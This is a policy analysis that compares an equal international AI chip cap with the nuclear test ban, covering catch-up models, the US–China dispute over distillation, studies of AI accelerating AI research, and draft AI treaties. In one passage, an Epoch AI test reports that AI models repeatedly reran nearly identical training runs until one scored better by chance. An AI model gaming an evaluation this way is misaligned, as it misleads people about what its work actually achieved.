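When the leader halts, the gap starts to shrink. The follower's own research continues at the same speed, but diffusion slows down because there is less left to learn. If the gap was *G*₀ when the leader halted, the follower catches up after

*T* = (1/δ) × ln(1 + δ*G*₀/*a*)

months. Suppose the gap is 100 points, the follower's own research adds 3.4 points a month and diffusion closes 13.2 percent of the gap each month. At the start the follower gains 16.6 points a month, so it is about six months behind. In the first six months after the halt it gains 69 points, and it needs another six months for the remaining 31.

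In Gan's full model, computation keeps growing and better AI makes research faster. The follower again starts six months behind and needs 12 months. Diffusion supplies 81 percent of its initial progress, and its own research runs at 13 percent of the leader's speed. Gan then makes the follower less dependent on diffusion and better at its own research.

| Share of initial progress from diffusion | Follower's own research capacity, relative to the leader's | Months to catch a halted leader |
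|---|---|---|
| 81 percent | 0.13 | 12.0 |
| 61 percent | 0.27 | 9.1 |
| 41 percent | 0.42 | 7.6 |
| None | 0.71 | 6.0 |
| None | 1.00 (the leader's compute) | 4.4 |

In the last case, the follower and the leader have equal compute, and the follower learns nothing from the leader. Research capacity doubles every year in the model, so the follower retraces the leader's last six months of work with more compute than the leader had at the time. It therefore still catches up in less than six months.

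The inputs are assumptions. Gan took the six-month lag and the 12-month catch-up time from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and chose the diffusion rate to reproduce them. The 81 percent therefore depends on the assumed catch-up time. In the simple formula, with the same catch-up time, the share from diffusion would be 94 percent for a four-month lag and 58 percent for an eight-month lag. Gan describes the numbers as illustrative.

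An equal chip cap would also differ from Gan's pause because it would stop or slow the growth in compute. If both states' compute stopped growing on the day the leader halted, the follower in the last row would need about 5.1 months instead of 4.4. More importantly, the leader would not halt under a cap. If both states did their own research at the same constant speed, only diffusion would close the gap. At Gan's fitted rate of 10.6 percent a month, diffusion would halve the gap in about six and a half months. Without diffusion, the gap would stay the same, or grow if the leader's better AI systems also made its research faster.

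### The dispute over Chinese distillation

Followers can learn from leaders by reading their papers, hiring their staff or stealing their secrets. They can also use distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a stronger one. The United States and China argued about this method in 2026. In an early example that Ho describes, a model called DistilBERT kept 97 percent of the stronger model's capabilities with about 3 percent of the training compute.

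In September three US security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of distilling American models on an industrial scale (*China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*, 2026). The agencies said these companies had made millions of requests to models including Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. They called distillation the core of the companies' development strategy and "not merely a supplement", and said it had saved them time and money. They acknowledged that distillation itself was a legitimate technique.

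In talks in July, Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique, according to Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026). One US official told Reuters that distillation was the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Reuters also reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and other documents, and found increasingly sophisticated ways of using American models' output. These documents are good evidence, independent of the American agencies' claims, that the practice is widespread.

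It is much harder to tell how much distillation contributed. Chan considered the campaigns serious but told Congress in April that they did not fully explain China's progress. He argued that distillation could improve a model only so much, and pointed to original Chinese research that American scientists recognised. Learning also goes in both directions. Hsiao (2026) reported in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* that prominent American developers were building products on Chinese models that anyone could download.

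Each government has an interest in having its version believed. American officials want to protect export controls and American companies' business, while China wants credit for its own research. Nobody has published a fair test, which would train the same Chinese model with and without output from American models.

*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) notes that the performance gap between American and Chinese models fell from nine to two percent in thirteen months. This shows that Chinese developers produced competitive models quickly. It does not show that they had learned the leaders' methods, so it does not prove, as some writers claim, that leads in AI do not last. A follower can narrow the gap through distillation, which means training its model on the answers of the leader's model, without learning how the leader trained that model. A country that depends on distillation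 could stay close behind but have trouble overtaking the leader, or it could fall back if the leader stopped offering its best models to the public.

### What data from uncapped years cannot show

Nearly all of this evidence comes from a period when the leading developers could expect more chips every year. According to *From AGI to ASI* (2026), the computation used in the largest training runs grew about fourfold a year over the last decade. Methods improved at the same time, so a statistical study can easily credit better methods with gains that came from, or depended on, more computation. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) raises this problem for estimates of how much progress additional research produces. It also affects any prediction of progress under a fixed number of chips.

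*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) suggests that a lasting limit on computation might also lead developers to look for methods that make better use of small training runs, as university researchers already do to some extent. Past data contain few such methods from the leading companies, perhaps because those companies had little reason to look for them.

Chinese developers are the closest real example of AI research under a chip limit. Chan told Congress that American export controls and a shortage of capital had pushed them toward efficiency. They built models that use only part of their network for each piece of text, found ways to process long documents with less computation and stored numbers less precisely. This suggests that scarcity can direct research toward efficiency. But these developers could also learn from American companies with far more chips, and Chan thought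 smuggled chips and computers rented abroad had probably helped them too. Under an equal cap, no competitor would run much larger experiments for the others to learn from.

A cap could also change how methods spread. With chips equal, better methods would be one of the few advantages left, so developers would have more reason to keep them secret. Rules on research or transparency might counter that secrecy. If developers rushed to experiment before the cap took effect, the initial lead could grow. The past data also come mostly from research done by people, and AI systems now do a growing share of the research.

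A lead could become more valuable even if progress slowed. Suppose that under a cap, efficiency grew only 1.5-fold a year, but secrecy lengthened the leader's advantage from 6 months to 24. The leader's 100,000 chips would then be worth 225,000 of the follower's, compared with 173,000 for a six-month lead when efficiency triples every year.

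## Where the test ban is a good precedent for an AI chip cap and where it is not

Like the test ban, an equal chip cap would set one rule for every party and leave each with the know-how it already had. The two differ in most other respects, and several of those differences affect how long an advantage in know-how would last and how much it would matter.

| Feature | Test ban | Equal AI chip cap |
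|---|---|---|
| What the rule forbids | All nuclear explosions | Having or using more than a set number of AI chips |
| What stays legal | Keeping weapons, designing new ones, simulation, subcritical experiments | Training models, testing ideas and running finished systems, within the limit |
| Whether legal work produces new know-how | Yes, mostly about weapons close to those already tested | Yes, including better ways to use the limited chips |
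| Whether know-how decays or grows | Hands-on skill decays as designers retire, while codes improve | Skills stay in practice and methods keep improving, so old methods soon lose their value |
| How know-how spreads | Sharing between allies, espionage | Publications, hiring, distillation, downloadable models, theft |
| Who holds it | Government laboratories | Mostly private companies |
| What a lead is worth | More kinds of trusted warhead, but little extra power to deter | Possibly better products, weapons and cyberattacks, and faster AI research |

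### An equal limit that is worth more to one side

The closest nuclear counterpart to an equal chip cap is the failed American proposal to allow tests with yields of up to 1.8 kilograms of TNT equivalent, which would have favoured the state with the best instruments. A cap of 100,000 chips would similarly favour a state with better methods, because it could do more with the same number of chips.

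Negotiators solved the problem by lowering the limit to zero, because when no explosions are allowed, no state can get more out of its allowance than another. They could not do this with chips unless they were willing to give up advanced AI. If they lowered a cap from 100,000 chips to 10,000, a state three times as efficient as its rival would still have three times the effective compute. Its lead might shrink somewhat if its best methods worked only in large training runs.

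### What each rule takes away

The test ban did not limit existing weapons. A chip cap would limit the use of finished AI systems, because developers need chips to run them for users as well as to train models and test research ideas. A state under a cap would have to divide its chips among these uses.

An equal chip cap could magnify a difference in know-how, because chips that are providing services can't be used for training and research at the same time. Suppose two states each have 100,000 chips and want to provide the same AI services at home. State B needs 60,000 chips for this, but state A needs only 20,000 because its models run three times as efficiently. That leaves A with 80,000 chips for training and research and B with 40,000. If A is also three times as efficient at training and research, it gets six times as much from its remaining chips as B does. These numbers are invented,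 and A might prefer to use some of its spare chips to offer more services. The test ban created no such trade-off, because deployed warheads don't take up supercomputer time that could go to weapons research.

A chip cap would also require the leading country to give up more than the test ban did. The United States gave up relatively little when it stopped testing, because its weapon technology had already plateaued. By contrast, American AI companies say their greatest need is more chips, according to Chris McGuire, who worked on technology policy in the Biden White House. In the Council on Foreign Relations' 2026 podcast *U.S.-China AI Race Escalates + Chip Bans Aren’t Working*, he estimated that the Chinese company Huawei would produce at most about 4 percent as much AI computing power that year as the American company Nvidia.

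China also has imported chips, so the two countries' stocks differ less than that. An equal cap would still remove a large American advantage, whereas the test ban left China with a much smaller arsenal than the American one. A follower therefore has more to gain from an equal chip cap than from a test ban, even if the leader keeps its better methods.

### Trained models as stored know-how

Unlike a test archive, which needs experienced people to interpret it, a trained AI model stores the results of an expensive training run in a form that anyone with the file and suitable chips can use. Barnett notes that developers may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train a leading model but only a few to run it. The largest openly published models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Nobody has yet found a way to prove to a rival that every copy of a model is gone. A state could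 therefore keep using a model trained before the cap, and its rivals could not rule this out.

Models can also help with research. In August 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, began an 11-week study of whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively credited AI assistance with about 80 percent of the current acceleration. The speedup estimate is uncertain. It ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 when METR included other companies' models.

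A test by the research group Epoch AI points the other way. The group gave Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 hours of chip time each and asked them to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports that Sol's method achieved only 15 percent of the human method's gain, after an adjustment for slower training, and that Fable 5's method did not help. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs until one scored better by chance. Newer models that already knew the human method did better but still did not match it.

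The two findings are compatible. Epoch AI asked the models to complete a whole project alone, on a single problem. At Anthropic, experienced researchers can choose the problems and check the answers, so AI can speed up their work without being able to replace them.

A chip cap would limit this speed-up, because researchers need chips to find out which ideas work. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula in which research progress is proportional to

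labour^0.55 × computation for experiments^0.45

Labour here includes work by people and AI. If AI doubles the labour and computation stays fixed, research goes 2^0.55 ≈ 1.46 times as fast. If computation doubles as well, research goes twice as fast. Tadepalli argues that Anthropic had good reason to add computation as AI made its researchers more productive, and that allowing for this reduces AI's share of the acceleration to less than half. If so, a limit on chips would slow even a company with excellent AI researchers. But it would not make two states equal, because the one with better AI researchers would still progress faster with the same chips.

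### What a lead is worth

A slightly better warhead makes little difference between states that can already destroy each other's cities. Suppose 100 of a state's warheads would survive an attack and each has a 90 percent chance of working. On average, 90 would explode. Better know-how might raise that to 95, but 90 would deter an enemy about as well. Weapon know-how matters more for destroying well-protected targets or fitting several warheads on one missile. Still, the American lead did not stop Russia or China from deterring the United States, which may help explain why both could accept that lead for decades.

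There is no obvious point at which a state has enough AI. In *AI and the A-bomb*, Klyman and Piliero (2024) list as one difference between AI and nuclear weapons that AI "has advantages that don't plateau". A better system can be useful in business, cyberattacks, military planning and AI research, and its use in AI research could make a lead compound.

Suppose that state A gets 1.5 times as much from each chip as state B, that AI systems do all the research, and that both states use the same amount of computation for experiments. By Tadepalli's formula, A's research goes 1.5^0.55 ≈ 1.25 times as fast as B's. In a year in which B's efficiency triples, A's grows by a factor of 3^1.25 ≈ 3.95, and A's lead widens from 1.5 to almost 2. But if B learns enough from A to close half of that gap, measured on a logarithmic scale, the lead ends the year at about 1.4, slightly smaller than it began. A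 lead can therefore compound, but copying can prevent this.

McGuire expected the gap between American and Chinese models to widen as AI helped improve AI, but he also thought distillation would become more useful to China as American models got better. Sebastian Mallaby, who hosted the podcast, doubted that a lead of three to six months mattered much, since companies and armies may need longer to put a new model to use. McGuire replied that faster adoption could not make up for a lead of 18 to 24 months. If he is right, the secrecy that an equal cap might encourage would be dangerous if it turned a short lead into a long one.

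A technology race is particularly dangerous when the competitors are closely matched, according to a model by Stafford and colleagues described in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), a review of 43 works. If so, a cap that made rivals more equal would also need to slow the race.

### Companies hold most of the know-how

McNamara (2024) points out in *Nuclear Arms Control Policies and Safety in Artificial Intelligence* that governments develop and closely guard nuclear weapons, whereas private companies drive progress in AI. Klyman and Piliero count 51 notable AI models built by companies in 2023 and only two built by governments. The United States was sharing its own secrets when it gave Britain warhead designs, but a government that wanted to offer AI methods to a rival in return for its signature would first have to get them from competing companies.

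Those companies guard their methods closely. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential information that could speed up other AI developers.

Competition also means that a company's lead is not automatically its country's lead. Suppose five American companies split a national cap of 100,000 chips equally and keep their methods secret. Each has 20,000 chips, and some repeat experiments that others have already done. A rival country that put all its chips into one project could avoid this waste and run larger experiments. Competition might produce better ideas, but an equal national cap could still favour the country that found it easier to pool its researchers.

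On the other hand, companies leak more than weapons laboratories do. Their staff change jobs, and they sell access to their models, which makes distillation possible. Many models only one generation behind the best are free to download, according to Klyman and Piliero. Even strict secrecy might not keep rivals far behind. According to Hatz, Ord studied how Soviet spies penetrated the Manhattan Project and concluded that AI developers with equally good security would still lose key ideas. The Soviet Union needed years to turn stolen information into a bomb, but a thief with enough chips could run a stolen model almost at once.

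### A rush before the cap starts

France and China used the last months before the test ban to gather data and finish warheads. Before a chip cap took effect, governments could similarly buy more chips or make heavier use of the ones they had.

Barnett warns that states expecting a ban on advanced AI development might stockpile chips so they could hide some from inspectors, and might refuse to include military data centres in the ban. Hidden chips would let a state keep gaining know-how for years, whereas France could not store nuclear tests for later use.

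An early training run is more like a last test, because the state keeps the result after the limit takes effect. Suppose a state trains a model on a million chips for three months, just before it must cut its stock to 100,000. The same run would take 30 months under the cap. A rival that later trained a model on 100,000 chips for three months would need methods ten times as efficient to match the first model. That would take about two years if efficiency tripled every year, or less if the rival could copy the first model's abilities. In the meantime, the first state could use its model for research or to produce training data for its next model.

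Political pressure would probably discourage such a rush less than it did in the 1990s. France announced its tests in advance and faced large protests, but an early training run would look like ordinary business. Governments that wanted more time could also prolong the negotiations, as China did in Geneva. The draft treaty *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would restrict further training of models that predate the agreement. This would reduce the reward for an early run, but a state would still have the model it had trained.

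### Which states might refuse

In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international body would have controlled all dangerous nuclear activities. Boudreaux and colleagues, cited by Hatz, conclude that the Soviet Union rejected the plan because it saw it as an attempt to secure American dominance. They expect rivals to find an AI proposal equally unfair if it locks in one country's lead. Ghose made a similar complaint about the test ban, though that complaint explains only part of India's refusal to sign.

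American critics of cooperation with China disagree about whether Beijing would want an AI agreement. McGuire said on the Council on Foreign Relations podcast that China sees arms control as a tactic the United States used to make the Soviet Union lose the Cold War. Dodge and Hochberg (2026) argue in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake* that China strongly favours AI arms control because it is behind, would benefit if others slowed down and intends to cheat.

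Each view could be right about a different agreement. A ban on training better models would preserve the American lead for as long as the ban lasted, so China would have good reason to object. An equal chip cap would remove the American advantage in chips and preserve only the lead in methods, so China might accept it and the United States might refuse. The state with the most know-how can also hold out, as the United States has done by not ratifying the test ban.

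Countries without leading AI companies would have a different complaint. Under an equal cap, such a country could have the same allowance as the United States but lack the money to buy the chips and the experience to use them well. Hatz notes a concern in the research that control by a club of technologically advanced states could deepen global inequality, a criticism people also make of the nuclear order. If the agreement could not take effect until all these countries ratified it, each would have the veto that India got in 1996.

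### The dispute over nuclear analogies

Dodge and Hochberg reject the comparison with arms control altogether, in a passage that, by their own account, the AI model Claude mostly wrote. They argue that AI is a general industrial capability and that countries compete over its inputs, namely chips, factories, talent and electricity. The same model can draft a legal document, write fraudulent emails and help design a protein, and an inspector would see no change in what the country owned. They conclude that inspections and numerical limits cannot work and that the United States should instead deny China these inputs.

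This is a good argument against a treaty that bans particular uses of AI, but a cap on chips does not depend on how the chips are used. Dodge and Hochberg instead recommend strict export controls that extend to chips already abroad, but these would also require governments to find and track chips. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) defends borrowing from nuclear policy on the grounds that the training of leading models is detectable, quantifiable and concentrated.

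Scher (2025), in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, writes that an H100 chip uses about as much power as a home, so a data centre with 50,000 of them uses as much as a town. Scher thinks small clusters would be much harder to find. Governments would also have to count rented chips. Dodge and Hochberg cite a Reuters review that found at least eleven Chinese organisations seeking access to restricted American chips through cloud services.

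The START treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union is a better precedent for counting and capping than the test ban. It limited each side to 6,000 deployed warheads on 1,600 long-range missiles and bombers. But the owner's methods affect what a chip can accomplish far more than they affect the damage a warhead does. The sceptics' doubt that equal numbers would mean equal power is therefore more persuasive than their doubt that anyone could count the chips.

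Klyman and Piliero accept that governments can control access to powerful chips, but object that there is no clear line between peaceful and harmful AI systems. Nuclear power plants can operate without bomb-grade material, but a model that helps chemists find medicines might also help someone make a poison. A chip cap would restrict both uses, so it would probably cost the civilian economy far more than the test ban did. Klyman and Piliero prefer rules on conduct, like those in the 1972 US–Soviet agreement, which restrained dangerous manoeuvres at sea without limiting the ships themselves.

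People who use nuclear analogies often claim less for them than critics suggest. Scher, who helped draft a treaty to stop the development of superintelligence, says the precedents show that governments have done similar things before, not that doing them again would be easy. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) admits that no historical analogy fits AI perfectly. It uses nuclear arms control partly because AI researchers already know its basic ideas, which makes the analogy easier to explain but not more accurate.

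Hatz gives a stronger defence, arguing that nuclear history can supply concepts and warnings even where the technologies differ, and that it is useful to discover that a successful nuclear policy would fail for AI. Whether a lesson carries over then depends largely on which features of the nuclear case it relies on. The warning about a rush applies to chips as well as to tests, because it requires only that governments can see a limit coming and can benefit by acting before it starts. A prediction that the leader in AI would stay ahead for thirty years would also require know-how to spread slowly, and in AI it spreads quickly.

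## What draft AI agreements do about know-how

Several groups of private researchers have drafted agreements to limit AI, none of which is in force. Each group had to decide how to treat developers who get more from the same chips than others do. An agreement can leave these developers' research free, restrict it or make it public. It can also offer something in return to the countries that are behind.

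None of the drafts is exactly an equal chip cap. The two written as treaties each set a training compute threshold that is the same for every state but still favours developers with better methods.

### Leaving research free

Miotti (2023), in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap for advanced artificial intelligence*, proposed a limit that, like the test ban, would leave most related research legal. States would ban AI systems that took more than 10^24 FLOP to develop and regulate those that took more than 10^21. Developers could still look for training methods that need less computation. But the draft also bans human-level AI and superintelligence, however little computation they take, so a project that openly aimed at either would be illegal.

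Miotti expected that better methods would weaken the limit, so the draft has states meet in Geneva at least once a year to review it. Miotti and Wasil's *Taking control* (2023), a companion policy paper, proposes the same yearly meeting. It also proposes that the United States and Britain, which it describes as leading AI development, adopt national limits first.

The threshold would have to fall quickly to keep the best permitted model at the same level. If algorithmic efficiency triples every year, a limit of 10^24 FLOP would have to drop to about 4 × 10^21 after five years and to 10^21 after a little over six. If efficiency grows tenfold a year, the limit would have to reach 10^21 in three years. Sixteen H100 chips running at 40 percent of full speed could do a 10^21 FLOP run in under two days, so inspectors would have to watch very small groups of chips.

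To choose the new threshold, delegates would need to know how efficient the best methods are. The leading developers know this best and would have a reason to understate it. Even a well-chosen threshold would preserve their relative lead.

Miotti's draft is in one respect much stricter than the test ban, which let states keep the weapons they had tested. The draft forbids states to possess or use AI systems above the threshold, as well as to develop them. If enforced, this rule would take away the know-how stored in trained models. But people all over the world have downloaded DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train, and no government could collect all the copies.

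American stockpile stewardship is the closest test-ban precedent for leaving research unrestricted. The weapons laboratories could not confirm under the ban that radically new designs worked, whereas AI developers could test new methods in training runs below the threshold. Many of the innovations that Barnett studied needed only a few chips. Leaving research unrestricted makes an agreement easier to negotiate and monitor, but its limit would constrain AI capabilities less each year as methods improved.

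### Restricting research

Aaron Scher and three colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants to stop the development of superintelligence, concluded that a limit on computation could not last without a limit on research. Their November 2025 draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, contains both.

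| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 FLOP | No approval or monitoring |
| Between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP | Allowed with approval and monitoring, using only methods on an official list |
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Banned |
| Further training of a model that predates the agreement, above 10^23 FLOP | Banned |

Any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s at 40 percent of full speed need 18 days to perform 10^22 FLOP and five years to perform 10^24, so nobody could easily carry out a banned run on unmonitored chips. States could otherwise own as many chips as they liked and use them to run existing models. The United States would thus still have more chips than China, but could no longer use them to train larger models.

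Scher and colleagues give three reasons for restricting research as well. If the computation needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, ordinary consumer computers will eventually be powerful enough to be dangerous. Progress can also come in sudden jumps, as when the Transformer delivered about two years' worth of improvement at once. And somebody might discover a way to build AI that hardly needs specialised chips.

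Article VIII of the draft therefore restricts four kinds of work:

- better training methods for general-purpose AI, if they would greatly increase its abilities or reduce the computation it needs;
- ways of training a model on scattered chips, or of evading the thresholds;
- advances in manufacturing AI chips;
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips.

An international technical body would decide which projects to ban and which to allow under supervision. States could not fund, teach or publish banned research. Work on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis or robots for a specific task, would remain legal as long as it did not advance general abilities. That boundary would be hard to draw, because a method for training a medical model with less compute may also work for a general one.

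#### How inspectors would check a research ban

Each state would set up an agency to stay in touch with researchers in neighbouring fields and to punish violations. American and Chinese officials could interview researchers, track where they worked and place auditors inside high-risk organisations. The agreement would protect whistleblowers and offer them asylum. Inspectors would also look for unfamiliar methods in permitted training runs, which could be a sign of secret research.

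Whether this is feasible depends on how many people inspectors need to watch. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. About 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, and millions or tens of millions have basic technical knowledge of AI. Two large governments could plausibly watch a few thousand people. The draft acknowledges that a small project with a few researchers and ordinary hardware would be much harder to find.

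Relying on interviews also means assuming that people do the research. Scher and colleagues wrote that the AI systems of August 2025 did not obviously seem capable of contributing much to creating superintelligence, so their draft focuses more on training than on what finished models do. METR's 2026 findings at Anthropic make that assumption look out of date. If AI systems can do much of the research, inspectors need to know what those systems are doing on permitted chips. Scher and colleagues warned that this kind of monitoring might become impossible if governments waited too long.

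#### The nuclear and scientific precedents

The draft's authors cite several earlier restrictions on knowledge:

- The US Atomic Energy Act of 1946 made information about nuclear weapons secret by default, even if a private researcher discovered it.
- The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 lets US agencies stop inventors from publishing or even using an invention.
- Biologists who met at Asilomar in California in 1975 agreed to avoid certain dangerous experiments with recombinant DNA.
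- From 1994, an international centre helped former Soviet nuclear scientists stay employed in peaceful work.

The two American laws are weak precedents for stopping research. They kept knowledge from others while the US government kept using and extending it, which is how a state preserves a lead. The Asilomar agreement did stop some work, but scientists adopted it voluntarily and it covered only some experiments. The centre for Soviet scientists helped people whose state had collapsed, whereas AI researchers would have to leave thriving companies. Scher and colleagues themselves say that such precedents show a measure is possible, not that it will work.

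#### What would happen to the American lead

The paper proposing the agreement lists among its costs that it "cedes the U.S. technological lead in AI". Chinese developers already have experience with larger training runs than the agreement would permit, because its limit of 10^24 FLOP is a quarter of what DeepSeek-R1 took to train. The ban on research is therefore unlikely to preserve the American lead. The list of approved methods would probably equalise the two countries further. An American company that wanted to use a secret method in a monitored run would have to get it onto the list, and China would have a veto over the body that maintains the list.

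This is closer to what Ghose wanted in 1996 than anything in the test ban, since AI laboratories would have to stop much of their research, while weapons laboratories could keep working under the treaty. But it faces the same obstacles as India's and Indonesia's proposals to widen the test ban. Scher and colleagues have a partial answer to the problem of inspections. Governments also want to continue the work, and Scher and colleagues rely on them becoming much more afraid of superintelligence to change that. They acknowledge that the political will does not yet exist.

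### Making the research public

The AI Futures Project, whose earlier scenario Gan used in his model of catching up, took almost the opposite approach in *AI 2040* in July 2026. Its Plan A is a scenario in which the United States and China agree to slow AI development, delaying superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The group presents this as a recommendation, not a prediction. Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author, told Rodriguez and Cox that the plan's first principle was to buy time and its second was "total research transparency".

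A supplement by the same group, *AI 2040 transparency plan*, explains what that would involve. Companies would do their research in data centres that American and Chinese auditors monitor. Anyone in the world could see almost all the code, documentation and experimental results. Members of the public could also buy computing time in these data centres and run experiments on unfinished models, with the same access as the companies' researchers.

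Trained models and much of the training data would stay secret. To make models harder to steal, the data centres would send out only about one megabyte per second, and the public would get a copy of everything sent. A one-terabyte file would take nearly twelve days to send at that speed, so the limit alone would not stop a patient thief. The thief would also have to hide the model in data that everyone could inspect.

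The same supplement compares total transparency with two more secretive arrangements. Under "filtered transparency", researchers would work inside a guarded site but could go home, and auditors would publish edited reports. Under "algorithmic security", researchers and auditors would have to stay on site and could not communicate with the outside. The table gives the group's rough estimates of how much algorithmic progress would leak under each arrangement. The last column illustrates the effect on a threefold lead in efficiency, assuming leaks close the same share of that lead, measured on a logarithmic scale.

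| Arrangement | Estimated share of progress that leaks | What remains of a threefold lead |
|---|---|---|
| Total research transparency | 67 percent | 1.4 times |
| Filtered transparency | 47 percent | 1.8 times |
| Algorithmic security | 14 percent | 2.6 times |

If the estimates are roughly right, a leader that already let its researchers come and go would lose only a little more of its advantage by publishing. A third of the progress would stay private even under total transparency, and some of that is probably in the training data. But the group calls its figures very rough and says its members are not security experts. Its estimates are also for leaks to secret projects in general, and Chinese companies with full access to the shared data centres might learn more than such projects would.

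#### Objections to Plan A and the authors' replies

A METR staff member who likes Plan A wrote on the blog Planned Obsolescence that, under the plan, governments would have to force some of the world's most powerful companies to give up extremely valuable intellectual property, and the United States would give up much of its lead over China. Part of that lead comes from having more chips, which Plan A would also regulate. The writer expected the world to end up with a more limited system of outside audits.

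Under the plan, others would catch up, including companies in other countries. The plan counts this as a benefit because shared methods make it less likely that a single company or government with the best AI will gain enormous power. This is a reasonable answer for someone who fears any concentration of power, but it will not persuade an American official who thinks the main danger is China getting ahead.

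The supplement concedes that publication would also help secret projects, but argues that keeping algorithms secret from a determined government is extremely hard anyway, so it is better to stop developers from discovering dangerous ones. It treats bad regulation as a greater concern than secret projects. At present, officials who want to know whether a new system is safe depend heavily on the company that built it. The METR staff member had experienced this problem directly, and had to justify in advance each piece of information that METR wanted to publish about AI companies. With open research, rival companies and independent scientists could check a company's safety claims.

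Critics have replied that published methods could increase the danger from models people have already downloaded. Some would rather stop researchers from sharing discoveries, since AI has advanced largely through open publication. Kokotajlo answered that such restrictions would probably make it harder for the public to judge the risks, though he was open to stricter measures if governments became willing.

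The authors also expected openness to slow research by itself, because a company gains less from a discovery that its competitors see at once. This is doubtful, since companies can still profit from being first and many researchers like to publish. One of the authors has since accepted that most of the slowdown would have to come from regulation. In Plan A, the two governments would directly limit algorithmic progress and let most improvement come from larger training runs. An equal chip cap would do nearly the reverse, so openness under such a cap would spread new methods while nothing stopped developers from looking for more.

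The United States shared nuclear know-how with Britain, an ally, but never gave a rival anything like full access to its test archive. Plan A would have it give China that kind of access to its AI know-how. In return, the United States could see what Chinese developers were doing. This matters more in AI than in nuclear testing because a secret AI project could use the same methods and chips as a legal one.

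### Compensating the countries that are behind

An agreement could leave the leader's know-how alone and give other countries something else.

**Unequal caps.** The most direct way to compensate a state for worse methods would be to allow it more chips. Suppose state A is three times as efficient as state B, and they agree to a total of 200,000 chips. If A gets 50,000 and B gets 150,000, they have the same effective compute. But if B learns enough to reduce A's advantage to 1.5 times, B will have twice A's effective compute until they change the caps. Each state would also have an incentive to appear less efficient than it was, and estimates of how much developers differ in efficiency vary too widely to settle a dispute about it.

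Neither Miotti nor Scher and colleagues propose different limits for different countries, and the idea seems to have no prominent supporter. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) surveys an older treaty that did set unequal limits, the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922. It allowed Japan three-fifths of the battleship tonnage of Britain or the United States. The treaty gave more to the countries that were already stronger, and Japan withdrew in the 1930s. A ratio that favoured the weaker side might be just as unpopular with the stronger one.

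**Access to models.** The open letter *Urging an international AI treaty* proposes giving countries access to safe AI models through an API, which lets people use a model without having a copy of it. Its signatories hope this would reduce the incentive to race. They also want a shared safety laboratory like CERN, the European physics centre. Access would give a country many of the benefits of better methods, but the provider could withdraw that access. A country could also train its own model on the provided model's answers, which is called distillation, so access might transfer more know-how than the provider intended.

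MIRI's draft makes access to AI chips part of the incentive to join. Members could run the chips under supervision, while other countries could not get them. Scher and colleagues compare this with the NPT, under which countries without nuclear weapons can use nuclear technology for peaceful purposes if they accept inspections.

**Shared benefits.** Under Miotti's draft, states would "collaborate in good-faith" on distributing the benefits of safe AI around the world, but the draft sets no amounts, deadlines or penalties. India and other non-aligned states had years of experience with a similar promise in the NPT, whose nuclear-armed members agreed to negotiate on disarmament in good faith. A country deciding whether to accept a permanent disadvantage would probably want a more specific commitment.

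**Scheduled review.** A follower may find it easier to accept a disadvantage for five years than permanently. Under Miotti's draft, a yearly conference could change the thresholds. Finke examines how an agreement might relax its limits over time and recommends a fixed first period, during which a new international organisation would work out the conditions for safe development. Finke would also let states withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice. That figure is based on the fastest construction of a leading AI data centre so far, to give members time to respond if an outsider started building one.

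Review dates create another problem. Finke warns that developers who expect a limit to end could spend the preceding months preparing for a burst of activity. The state with the best unused methods would gain most when the limit rose. A rival might therefore want to know about those methods before agreeing to any increase, which could turn the review into a dispute about secrecy.

The dispute over whether the United States had promised Russia advanced computers in return for supporting the test ban shows the risk of informal compensation. AI companies and their governments could be just as reluctant to share their best models with a rival, so a follower would be wise to get any offer in writing.

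### Where US–China talks stand in December 2026

The AI agreements that the American and Chinese governments have announced do not limit chips, training or research. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that the two governments held their first AI dialogue in September 2026. During President Xi Jinping's visit to the United States that month, they agreed to hold another round by November and to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. According to the official statements quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), the dialogue will cover risks and benefits. The White House calls it the Super Intelligence Dialogue, using Trump's preferred name for AI.

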